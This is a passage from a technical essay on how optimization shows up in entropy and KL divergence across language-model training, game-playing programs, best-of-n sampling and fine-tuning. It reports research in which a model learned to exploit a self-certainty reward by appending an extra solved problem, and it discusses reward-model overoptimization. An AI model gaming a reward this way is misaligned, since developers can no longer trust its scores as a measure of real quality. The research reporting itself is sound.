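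Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reported that they also improved reasoning by rewarding low token entropy, without using correct answers. Another approach uses no reward and directly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. After ten training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six tests had risen from 29.2% to 51.1%.

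The training used no correct answers, but Gao and colleagues needed them to choose the training problem. They looked for a problem that the model solved only some of the time, which they could identify only by checking its answers. Average scores could differ by a factor of two between runs with identical settings. The researchers report peak performance when comparing different models, so that comparison also involves some selection by outcome.

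In Gao and colleagues' training curves, average accuracy on four mathematics tests peaked at about step 10, then fell while entropy continued to fall. They conclude that the method reshapes the model's distribution and does not teach it anything new.

The effect also depended on the starting model. The same training barely helped Llama-3.1-8B, raising its average from 23.6% to 24.3%, and it lowered the score from 44.1% to 39.1% for a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues combined the two methods, reinforcement learning after entropy minimization improved the model, but the reverse order made it steadily worse. This fits the earlier finding that models are harder to improve once they have lost their entropy, although here a short period of entropy minimization did not prevent later learning.

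### From confidence to a single repeated character

Longer training with a reward for low entropy can reduce a model's output to meaningless repetition. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a negative-entropy reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model that already produced a fair number of repetitive replies. After a few updates, the model produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt.

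In a long run of one character, the next character is easy to predict, so each token has very low entropy and the reply earns a high reward. Once some sampled replies contain such runs, training makes them more common. A larger model with 3 billion parameters did not collapse immediately. Its accuracy rose and then steadily declined, while its replies tended to get longer.

Zhao and colleagues prefer a different measure of confidence, self-certainty, which is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to the model's predictions. Entropy depends mostly on the likely tokens, whereas self-certainty weights every token equally and so depends heavily on how low the model's probabilities are for the unlikely ones.

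The two measures can therefore rank policies differently. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a policy that gives them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has an entropy of 0.16 bits and a self-certainty of 2.9 bits. A policy that splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens and gives the third one chance in a million has more varied outputs, with an entropy of 1 bit, but a higher self-certainty of 5.7 bits. Strong optimization pressure toward confidence need not produce low entropy if the reward is self-certainty.

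Training on self-certainty raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, close to the 63.6% it reached with rewards for correct answers. But the model could also learn to exploit this reward. When a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty scores, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. The easy extra text raised the average score, but replies became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Calculating the scores with the current version of the model prevented this in the researchers' experiments.

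Training a model until it repeats one character is strong optimization pressure, but the pressure favours confidence rather than an outcome such as a correct answer. Suppose a base model falls into such a loop once in 1,000 replies, and none of its other replies is as confident. A policy that always loops then has about 10 bits of optimization power if replies are ranked by confidence, but zero bits if they are ranked by correctness.

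The looping policy's KL divergence from the base model is at least 10 bits. For a policy that has settled on an answer the base model already gave 60% of the time, the divergence can be as low as 0.74 bits. Both policies may have almost no entropy, and the same reward for confidence could produce either one at different stages of training or with different starting models.

A KL penalty can keep the policy closer to its starting point. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward, changing the penalty's strength had little effect on MATH500 accuracy. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, the model scored 8.1% without the penalty and 15.3% with a moderate one.

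## Strong policies that stay varied: games and training that rewards variety

Random rewards can make a policy predictable without selecting for any outcome. A policy can also be as strong as its task allows and still have high output entropy. The theorem in the first section, that some optimal policy is always deterministic, applies to a single decision maker whose surroundings don't adapt to its habits, so it doesn't cover games against opponents who do. Developers can also choose a training objective whose best solution is varied.

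### Matching pennies and poker

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. One of them, the matcher, wins a penny if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. An opponent who notices that the matcher favours one side will always show the other. The more predictable the matcher is, the more this costs:

| Chance that the matcher shows heads | Entropy | Average loss per round to an opponent who exploits it |
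|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.2 pennies |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.8 pennies |
| 100% | 0 | 1 penny |

Only the fair coin is safe, and it has the highest possible entropy for two options. When both players use it, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound methods of self-play (training against copies of oneself) converge to an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game, an equilibrium player doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

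A policy might start by imitating someone who shows heads 90% of the time, then train against an opponent who exploits that bias. At equilibrium, its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.74 bits. An observer who took low entropy as a sign of optimization would mistake the starting policy for the optimized one.

The best strategy isn't always the most random one, though. If two heads pay the matcher 3 pennies and the other payoffs stay the same, the matcher should show heads only a third of the time. This strategy has 0.92 bits of entropy and wins an average of a third of a penny per round. A matcher who used a fair coin would only break even against an opponent who always showed tails.

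In poker, the right amount of randomness depends on the hand. Suppose there is $100 in the pot in the final round, and a player who is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one can bet $100. To call, the opponent must risk $100 to win $200. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling gains the opponent nothing on average, so no response can exploit the bettor. The bettor reaches that proportion by always betting the unbeatable hand and betting the worthless one half the time. This optimal policy has zero entropy with the unbeatable hand and 1 bit with the worthless one.

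Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, used mixed strategies of this kind against leading professionals in 2019. One of them, Darren Elias, told Carnegie Mellon University (2019) that this was the program's major strength. He said human players try to do the same, but most can't randomize perfectly and consistently. According to Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Pluribus played thousands of hands against 15 experts over 12 days without adjusting its strategy to them, and they found no weakness to exploit.

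Pluribus is a clear case of a policy that came from eight days of self-play, beat experts and remained unpredictable by design. It may still have a weakness that twelve days of play against humans didn't expose, and the equilibrium guarantee doesn't extend to games with more than two players.

### Search that stays close to human play

Strong play can differ from human play, which matters when a program has to cooperate with people. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta AI and several universities looked for policies that were both strong and human-like by penalizing search for moving away from a model of human play.

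*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) begins with chess and Go, where the best existing predictors of human moves were pure imitation models. These models tended to play worse than the strong players they imitated. Programs that learned by self-play were far stronger, but often played in ways people found hard to understand.

Game programs of this type combine a policy network with a value network. The online essay *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* describes the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as estimating which moves are normal in a position, and its value network as estimating how likely the position is to lead to a win. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to decide which move to explore next. It adds a move's estimated value to a bonus, which is larger for moves the policy network considers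 likely and shrinks as the search explores the move more often. The search stays close to the policy network when the bonus is large, and picks the move with the highest estimated value when the bonus is tiny. Earlier work had shown that this procedure approximately maximizes value minus a KL penalty for diverging from the policy network's distribution.

Jacob and colleagues used networks trained on human games and varied the size of the bonus. In chess, their strongest imitation model predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Search with a moderate bonus raised this to 54.3%, and search with the smallest bonus lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, the figures for professional games were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. Search also made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the imitation model and still predicted human moves better than that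 model did.

These policies moved away from the reference policy and closer to human play, which is possible because an imitation model only approximates how people play. Strong players plan ahead, and a network that picks moves without searching doesn't fully capture that planning. In chess, search improved move prediction more for higher-rated players, which fits this explanation. A policy can therefore have a large KL divergence from an imitation model without having become less human-like.

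Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an optimal policy may need to be random to avoid being predictable. Success also depends on cooperation, so a player has to understand how others are likely to behave.

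For this game, Jacob and colleagues modified an algorithm called hedge, which simulates a turn many times and shifts each player toward the orders that would have done best against the others' simulated choices. They added a penalty equal to λ times the policy's KL divergence from a human imitation policy, so a larger λ keeps the search closer to human play. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

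A mild penalty therefore improved the score, although a penalty normally restricts what an optimizer can do. The search without the penalty was probably solving a slightly wrong problem, because it assumed that the other players would also follow its calculations, when many of them played like people.

Bakhtin and colleagues added self-play training and let λ vary between simulated players. Their program, Diplodocus, entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. In each game, one program played against six people who didn't know which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be 14.3%. They ranked first and third among participants who played at least five games. DORA, a program trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13%, even though it had been superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

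The margins of error were about 4 percentage points, and the researchers say the result doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The comparison with DORA is more informative. In a separate test, DORA and a similar program that started from human imitation both moved further from human play as they trained, while one version of Diplodocus improved its score and still predicted human moves well.

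Most of these experiments measured how often a policy's most likely move matched the human's. That doesn't directly measure entropy, because a policy can have the same most likely move whether it plays that move 40% or 100% of the time. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues also found that search, after some adjustment of its probabilities, better matched the whole distribution of human moves. Bakhtin and colleagues used the penalty to control variety directly. They set Diplodocus's λ 100 times larger on the first turn than on later turns, so that its openings would be more diverse and more human-like.

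### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers of language models often use the same penalty. With π for the policy, ρ for the reference policy and R(x) for the reward of output x, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from ρ. The policy that does this best is

π*(x) = ρ(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

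*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives this from the identity in the first section, which rewrites the penalty as a reward for variety plus a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference policy. At the optimum, R(x) + β log ρ(x) − β log π(x) must be the same for every output, since otherwise moving a little probability from one output to another would improve the objective. Solving for π(x) gives the formula.

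The four replies from the first section show how β controls entropy. The reference policy gives A 70% of the time, B 20%, C 9.9% and D 0.1%. If D earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, these are the exact optima for four values of β:

| β | Probability of D | Entropy | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.18 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 1.56 bits | 0.73 bits |
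| 0.1 | 95.7% | 0.31 bits | 9.28 bits |
| 0.05 | More than 99.999% | Less than 0.001 bits | 9.97 bits |

Every policy in the table is fully optimized for its own objective. The first two have higher entropy than the reference policy's 1.16 bits. As β falls and the reward gets more weight, entropy rises before it collapses. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a varied policy into a nearly deterministic one.

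*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the 2026 paper discussed in the first section, shows how extreme this sensitivity can be. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward one exp(0.1/β) times as likely. For β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common setting, this is a factor of more than 10⁴³. A reward model could easily score two equally good poems 0.1 apart, and the optimal policy would then practically never produce the lower-scored one.

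*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives some probability to every output the reference policy can produce. The premise is true, but it offers little protection in practice because those probabilities can be tiny. In the last row of the table, A, B and C all remain possible, yet together they appear about twice in a million replies.

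GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned 1 point if the model formatted it correctly. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the training runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which was more likely at the start.

The formula doesn't fully explain this result, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the reference policy's odds, however small β is. A run that settled on 2 can't have reached that optimum. Some of the collapse must have come from the training process, for example chance differences in which number the model sampled.

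The proposed remedy is to give rare good answers a larger reward. It uses the most likely answer above a quality threshold as an anchor, and raises the reward of every other good answer by β times the log of how many times likelier the anchor is under the reference policy. If A and D are both correct, A is the anchor and β is 0.01, A's reward is 1 and D's is 1.066. The bonus exactly cancels the reference policy's 700 to 1 odds in favor of A.

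| Policy when A and D are correct | Entropy | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, mostly A | 0.02 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Optimum with the bonus, half A and half D | 1 bit | 4.24 bits |

Both policies are always correct, so both have 0.51 bits of optimization power when a judge ranks replies only by correctness. But the more varied policy is about eight times as far from the reference policy, because it produces a reply that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

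With the bonus, many of the runs in the number experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still formatted them correctly. The gains were less clear on open-ended questions. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.01 functionally distinct replies per question before training, 3.96 after GRPO, and 4.14 and 4.62 after two versions of training with the bonus. The typical error was about 0.25, so only the largest of these differences is clear. An embedding-based measure of variety remained below its original level after every kind of training.

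### Outputs in proportion to reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the cause of collapse elsewhere. They argue that maximizing average reward inevitably concentrates a policy on a few outcomes, even with perfect exploration. They consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the gradient of average reward. If p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, the log of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

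pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Common outcomes therefore get larger updates. When A and D are both correct and B and C are wrong, A and D have the same advantage of 0.299. But A starts out 700 times as likely as D, so its update is 700 times as large and its lead over D grows.

This account may explain why runs in the number experiment collapsed further than the KL optimum required. The claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong, though. Any mixture of A and D earns the maximum average reward. The multiplier p comes from ordinary policy gradient. Under the natural policy gradient, the idealized algorithm mentioned in the section on mathematics, equal advantages would leave the odds between A and D unchanged. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum still includes every answer that the reference policy can give. The drift also slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage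 of a correct answer shrinks toward zero.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing an outcome's reward by its probability, which removes the advantage that common outcomes have. Under their idealized dynamics, the policy can then settle at probabilities proportional to the outcomes' rewards. If A and D each earn 1 point and the others earn nothing, the policy would choose A half the time and D half the time. In practice, the method estimates an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a group of sampled replies, and sets a minimum for that estimate.

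Sampling in proportion to reward lowers the average reward when mediocre answers also earn something. If one answer earns 1 point and ten others earn 0.1 each, the proportional policy gives the best answer only half the time. It has 2.66 bits of entropy and averages 0.55 points, while a policy that always gave the best answer would average 1. Whether the proportional policy counts as strongly optimized depends on whether the developers wanted the best answer or good coverage of the alternatives.

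For tasks with many correct solutions, coverage can be the goal. HypoSpace, a benchmark for language models, asks for many different hypotheses that fit the same evidence. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of all valid hypotheses that a trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
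| Logical rules that fit observed gene interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method was sensitive to its settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs was the highest score among 15 combinations of group size and probability limit. With groups of four replies, the method scored 17.6%, barely better than ordinary GRPO. Small groups give a crude estimate of how common an outcome is.

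A second comparison, on designing drug molecules, is harder to interpret. At the stricter of two quality thresholds, the method found 1,580 good molecules on one task, while the standard algorithm REINVENT found 418. But GX-Chen and colleagues had reported 1,614 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold. The two groups may have used different settings, so part of the apparent gain could come from a weak baseline.

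A policy can also reach varied outcomes while using only a few ways to reach each one. In a small grid world, Sinha and colleagues gave equal rewards to two destinations, one with 35 possible paths and the other with 7. The policy trained with ordinary GRPO went to the first destination almost every time. The policy trained with the modified version visited both about equally often but still settled on a few paths to each. If it used only one path to each, its entropy over paths would be 1 bit, compared with 5.4 bits for an even choice among all 42. As with the wedding stories, entropy averaged over individual steps could fail to reflect the balance between destinations.

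### Control tasks that need precise action

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning builds variety into the objective more simply, by adding α times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. In a one-step task, this is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The entropy bonus encourages exploration and can make a policy more robust to disturbances. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading method of this kind, performs well on many standard robotics benchmarks.

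Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the bonus can also lead a policy to the wrong actions. In their simplest example, the policy chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers from −0.1 to 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20 points. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point. A policy that maximizes only reward should choose the good state and then pick a number from −0.1 to 0.1.

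With α = 1, the entropy bonus reverses this choice. The entropy of an even spread over a continuous range is the natural logarithm of the range's width. In the good state, the policy has to keep its actions within a width of 0.2, for a total value of about 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.61. In the bad state, it loses a point but can spread its actions over the full width of 2, for a total of about −1 + ln 2, or −0.31. The bad state scores higher because all the actions there are equally poor, so the policy can choose among them at random. If we ignore the small discount on later rewards, the good state scores higher when α is below about 0.87.

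When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, it settled on the bad state, while PPO, which doesn't depend on an entropy bonus, learned the right choice. They also prove that adding states to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy optimum match the worst possible policy without changing the value of the ordinary optimum. This is a worst-case construction and doesn't show how often the problem arises naturally.

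Their simulations suggest that it does arise. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point the vehicle was about to leave the path, and only a narrow range of steering and braking could bring it back. SAC's value estimates, which included the future entropy bonus, were higher for turning further away, while estimates of ordinary reward from the same experience were higher for the correction that PPO had learned.

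To test this explanation, the researchers modified SAC to use the ordinary estimates wherever the two sets differed strongly. This change mostly corrected the failures of both the vehicle and the drone. That is good evidence that the entropy bonus caused the failures, since the rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

The bonus helped in other tasks. SAC outperformed PPO at hopping, balancing a two-link arm and finding a way around a wall, where the direct route toward the goal is a dead end. In the hopping task, SAC's policy leaned forward when more stable poses had higher estimated rewards, and this risky move later led to better results.

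Like the branching factor, average entropy doesn't show at which steps a policy varies its actions. For example, a driving policy with 2 bits of entropy on the 90% of steps where the road is easy, and none on the 10% where only one action is safe, averages 1.8 bits per step. A policy with 1.8 bits at every step has the same average, but it would sometimes choose an unsafe action on the steps where only one is safe.

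## Three ways to reach a target, at different distances from the start

Developers can get higher-scoring replies from a language model by drawing many replies and keeping the best, by reinforcement learning, or by training the model to imitate good examples. Policies that score equally well are often at different distances from the reference policy, so KL divergence doesn't measure the amount of optimization. It still looks like a better measure than entropy, because it at least reflects how far a policy has moved from the reference policy.

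### How far best-of-n moves a policy

Best-of-n is the simplest of these methods. The model writes n replies, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters stay the same, but the whole procedure is a new policy that favours high-scoring replies.

To find its KL divergence, give each reply a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference policy's replies that score lower. A reply from the reference policy is equally likely to have any rank. For the best of n replies to have rank u, one of them must land there and the other n − 1 must land below it. Best-of-n therefore makes a reply of rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected replies gives

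KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

This is 1.84 nats for n = 16, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 takes 60 times as much work but adds only about 4 nats.

For this one method, KL divergence tracks optimization. The average optimization power of the selected replies, as defined in the first section, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats. That is 3.38 nats for n = 16 and 7.49 for n = 1,000, both about a nat and a half more than the KL divergence.

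Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every reply is so improbable that the n draws almost never include the same one twice. It can be far too high when a few replies are common. In their example, the reference policy is a fair coin toss and heads is rewarded. However large n is, the resulting policy can't move further from the reference than always producing heads, which is a distance of 0.69 nats.

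The table compares the formula with exact values for the coin and for the four replies from the first section, with a judge who ranks D first, then C, B and A:

| n | Formula | Fair coin | Four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.69 nats | 1.68 nats |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.69 nats | 4.56 nats |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.69 nats | 6.91 nats |

The formula is rarely far off for long texts. If a model chooses evenly among a quadrillion texts, the formula's error is below 0.00001 nats even at n = 60,000, according to the bound from Beirami and colleagues. Short factual answers are more like the coin, and so is any task where a checker only marks replies right or wrong. If half of the reference policy's replies are right, choosing at random among the right ones can't move the policy more than 0.69 nats from the reference.

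### Reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect reward model before its replies get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of each reply.

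The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The reference policy here is the model each policy started from, a GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, because the policies increasingly favoured replies that the proxy overrated. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these curves fitted the gain R in gold score:

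- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how quickly the score improves and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants are fitted separately for each method. A larger proxy generally had a smaller β, so policies could move further from the start before their replies got worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

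Suppose, using invented constants, that α is 1 for both methods and β is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 4 nats, and at 16 nats its replies are no better than the reference policy's. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 7.4 nats, and at 16 nats it is still 90% of that peak.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and also to pass the point where that score peaked. Best-of-n always searches near the original policy, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same difference between the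 methods and adds that researchers watch KL divergence during training partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. One reason is that changes unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence. Suppose a reference policy uses British spelling in one reply out of 32 and the reward model ignores spelling. A policy that differs only in always using British spelling has a KL divergence of 5 bits from the reference but scores no better.

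The other reason is that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. If the reference policy approves half of the requests it receives and refuses the rest, a policy that approves everything can be only 1 bit away from it.

KL divergence works better within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy started out better and gained less.

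KL divergence also limits how much optimization can raise the average reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a standard inequality to show that the increase can't exceed the maximum reward times √(KL/2). If rewards range from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1. A small divergence therefore rules out a large gain, but the average reward may not rise at all even when the divergence is large. Aminian and colleagues also cite a result that best-of-n approaches the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence under certain conditions. Reinforcement learning in 2022 therefore probably moved much further than it needed to for the reward it achieved.

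### Reward as a common scale

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Both methods directly maximize the proxy score, and changes such as the switch to British spelling don't affect that score. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy score at first to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

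Proxy reward has no natural unit, though, so the researchers had to recentre and rescale their reward models' scores before comparing them. A one-point gain may also be easy or hard, depending on whether one in three of the reference policy's replies would achieve it or one in a million. With a checker that marks replies right or wrong, the score can't exceed 100%, so every policy that always passes looks equally optimized.

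Proxy reward also doesn't measure distance from the reference policy. If a reward model gives A and D the same score, "always A" and "always D" get the same proxy reward, even though the reference policy almost never gives D. A reward model can also score the replies of a model that learned by imitation after training, but a high score doesn't show that anyone selected for reward.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a policy's reply beats one from the reference policy. It doesn't depend on the units of reward, so it can be compared across reward models. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1), which is 94.1% for n = 16, 99.9% for n = 1,000 and 99.998% for n = 60,000. These values differ little at large n. Optimization power is logarithmic, so it separates the three cases more clearly, at 3.38, 7.49 and 11.58 nats, but neitherیmeasure shows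 distance from the start.

### Imitation and reward at equal accuracy

Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward, yet it can move a policy further than methods that use one. Suppose a checker accepts replies B, C and D, which together make up 30% of the reference policy's output. These policies always pass:

| Policy | Entropy | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with many draws: B, C and D in their original proportions | 0.95 bits | 1.74 bits |
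| Reinforcement learning that settles on B | 0 | 2.32 bits |
| Imitation of a teacher that always gives D | 0 | 9.97 bits |

All three have 1.74 bits of optimization power if the judge scores replies only on whether they pass. The imitator is by far the furthest from the reference policy because its teacher happened to favor a reply that was rare under that policy. If the teacher had always given B, imitation would have produced the same policy as reinforcement learning.

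Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation and reward experimentally in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They varied the training settings to produce dozens of models, so that they could compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task.

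They also measured forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before the new training. For the language models, they used six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more, most clearly after training on mathematics.

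In the chemistry experiment, the models trained by reinforcement learning were also much closer to the base model than the fine-tuned models at equal accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues plot this gap but don't state its size. To explain it, they compared four methods that differed in where the training replies came from and whether wrong replies counted against the model. Counting wrong replies against the model made little difference. The methods that stayed close to the base model trained on replies from the current policy, which is called on-policy training.

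On-policy training can only reinforce replies that the policy already produces, so it tends to find solutions near the starting point. For right-or-wrong rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized version of policy gradient ends at the correct policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a mathematical structure that neural networks generally lack. The ideal solution is the first row of the table, and real training can end up in the second.

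In supervised fine-tuning, the examples determine which policy the model moves toward. Shenfeld and colleagues took worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. The fine-tuned models therefore moved toward another model's style as well as toward correct answers, and a different teacher could have changed how far they moved.

A smaller experiment supports this interpretation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a label for an even number. One set of training examples labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. These labels were correct but arbitrary, and training on them caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers instead calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused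 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating a network trained with reinforcement learning also worked as well as using reinforcement learning directly.

Supervised fine-tuning can therefore keep a model close to its starting point if the training examples are close to what the model already produces. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar dependence on the teacher in larger models. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, and training on its outputs caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose outputs were already more like the teacher's.

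The results from 2022 and 2025 suggest an order, with best-of-n nearest to the start, reinforcement learning further away and imitation of another model often furthest. But none of these experiments compared all three, and they used different rewards. A learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to ever more extreme replies, so training against it may never stop changing the model. A right-or-wrong reward stops pushing the model to change once its answers are correct. This may be why reinforcement learning seems to move the model far from the start in one experiment and only a little in the other.

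The two groups also measured KL divergence in opposite directions, so their figures can't be compared directly. Gao and colleagues averaged over the trained policy's outputs, as in the identity from the first section. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly averaged over the base model's outputs, which gives a large value when the trained policy almost never produces something the base model often does. For best-of-n with 16 draws, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of 1.84 nats in the first direction and 12.2 in the second.

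### What KL divergence predicts about forgetting

In the digit experiment, a single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence on the new task fit both training methods and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence measured in the other direction explained 93%, while measures of how much the network's parameters had changed explained only 34% to 58%. With the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

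This is good evidence that KL divergence measures something real about how much a policy has changed, but not that it measures optimization, since the networks that imitated arbitrary labels moved farther from the start and forgot more.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning forgets less, testing Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They attributed the difference to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point, made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main cause.

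One of their comparisons complicates the account based on teachers. Models fine-tuned on their own correct replies, which should be close to what they already wrote, still forgot more than models trained by reinforcement learning at similar accuracy. This may be because repeated training on a fixed set of replies makes those replies too likely. Collecting new replies at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

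Chen and colleagues also found in a simulation that reinforcement learning's advantage in retaining old knowledge can depend on how varied the starting policy is. When the policy had a single peak, imitation forgot slightly less than reinforcement learning. When it had separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task, reinforcement learning could move the new-task peak and leave the other almost unchanged.

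Two studies from 2026 found exceptions to the link between KL divergence and forgetting. In one, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using reinforcement learning for one model and fine-tuning for another. The reinforcement learning model forgot less than the fine-tuned model despite a larger KL divergence. It also kept 68% of the attention heads (small components of the network) that the original model had relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the fine-tuned model.

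The comparison differs from the one in *RL's Razor* in ways that could matter. Rojas Nunez and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, so the final model's distance from the original includes both stages of training. They also measured KL divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and they tested only one small model.

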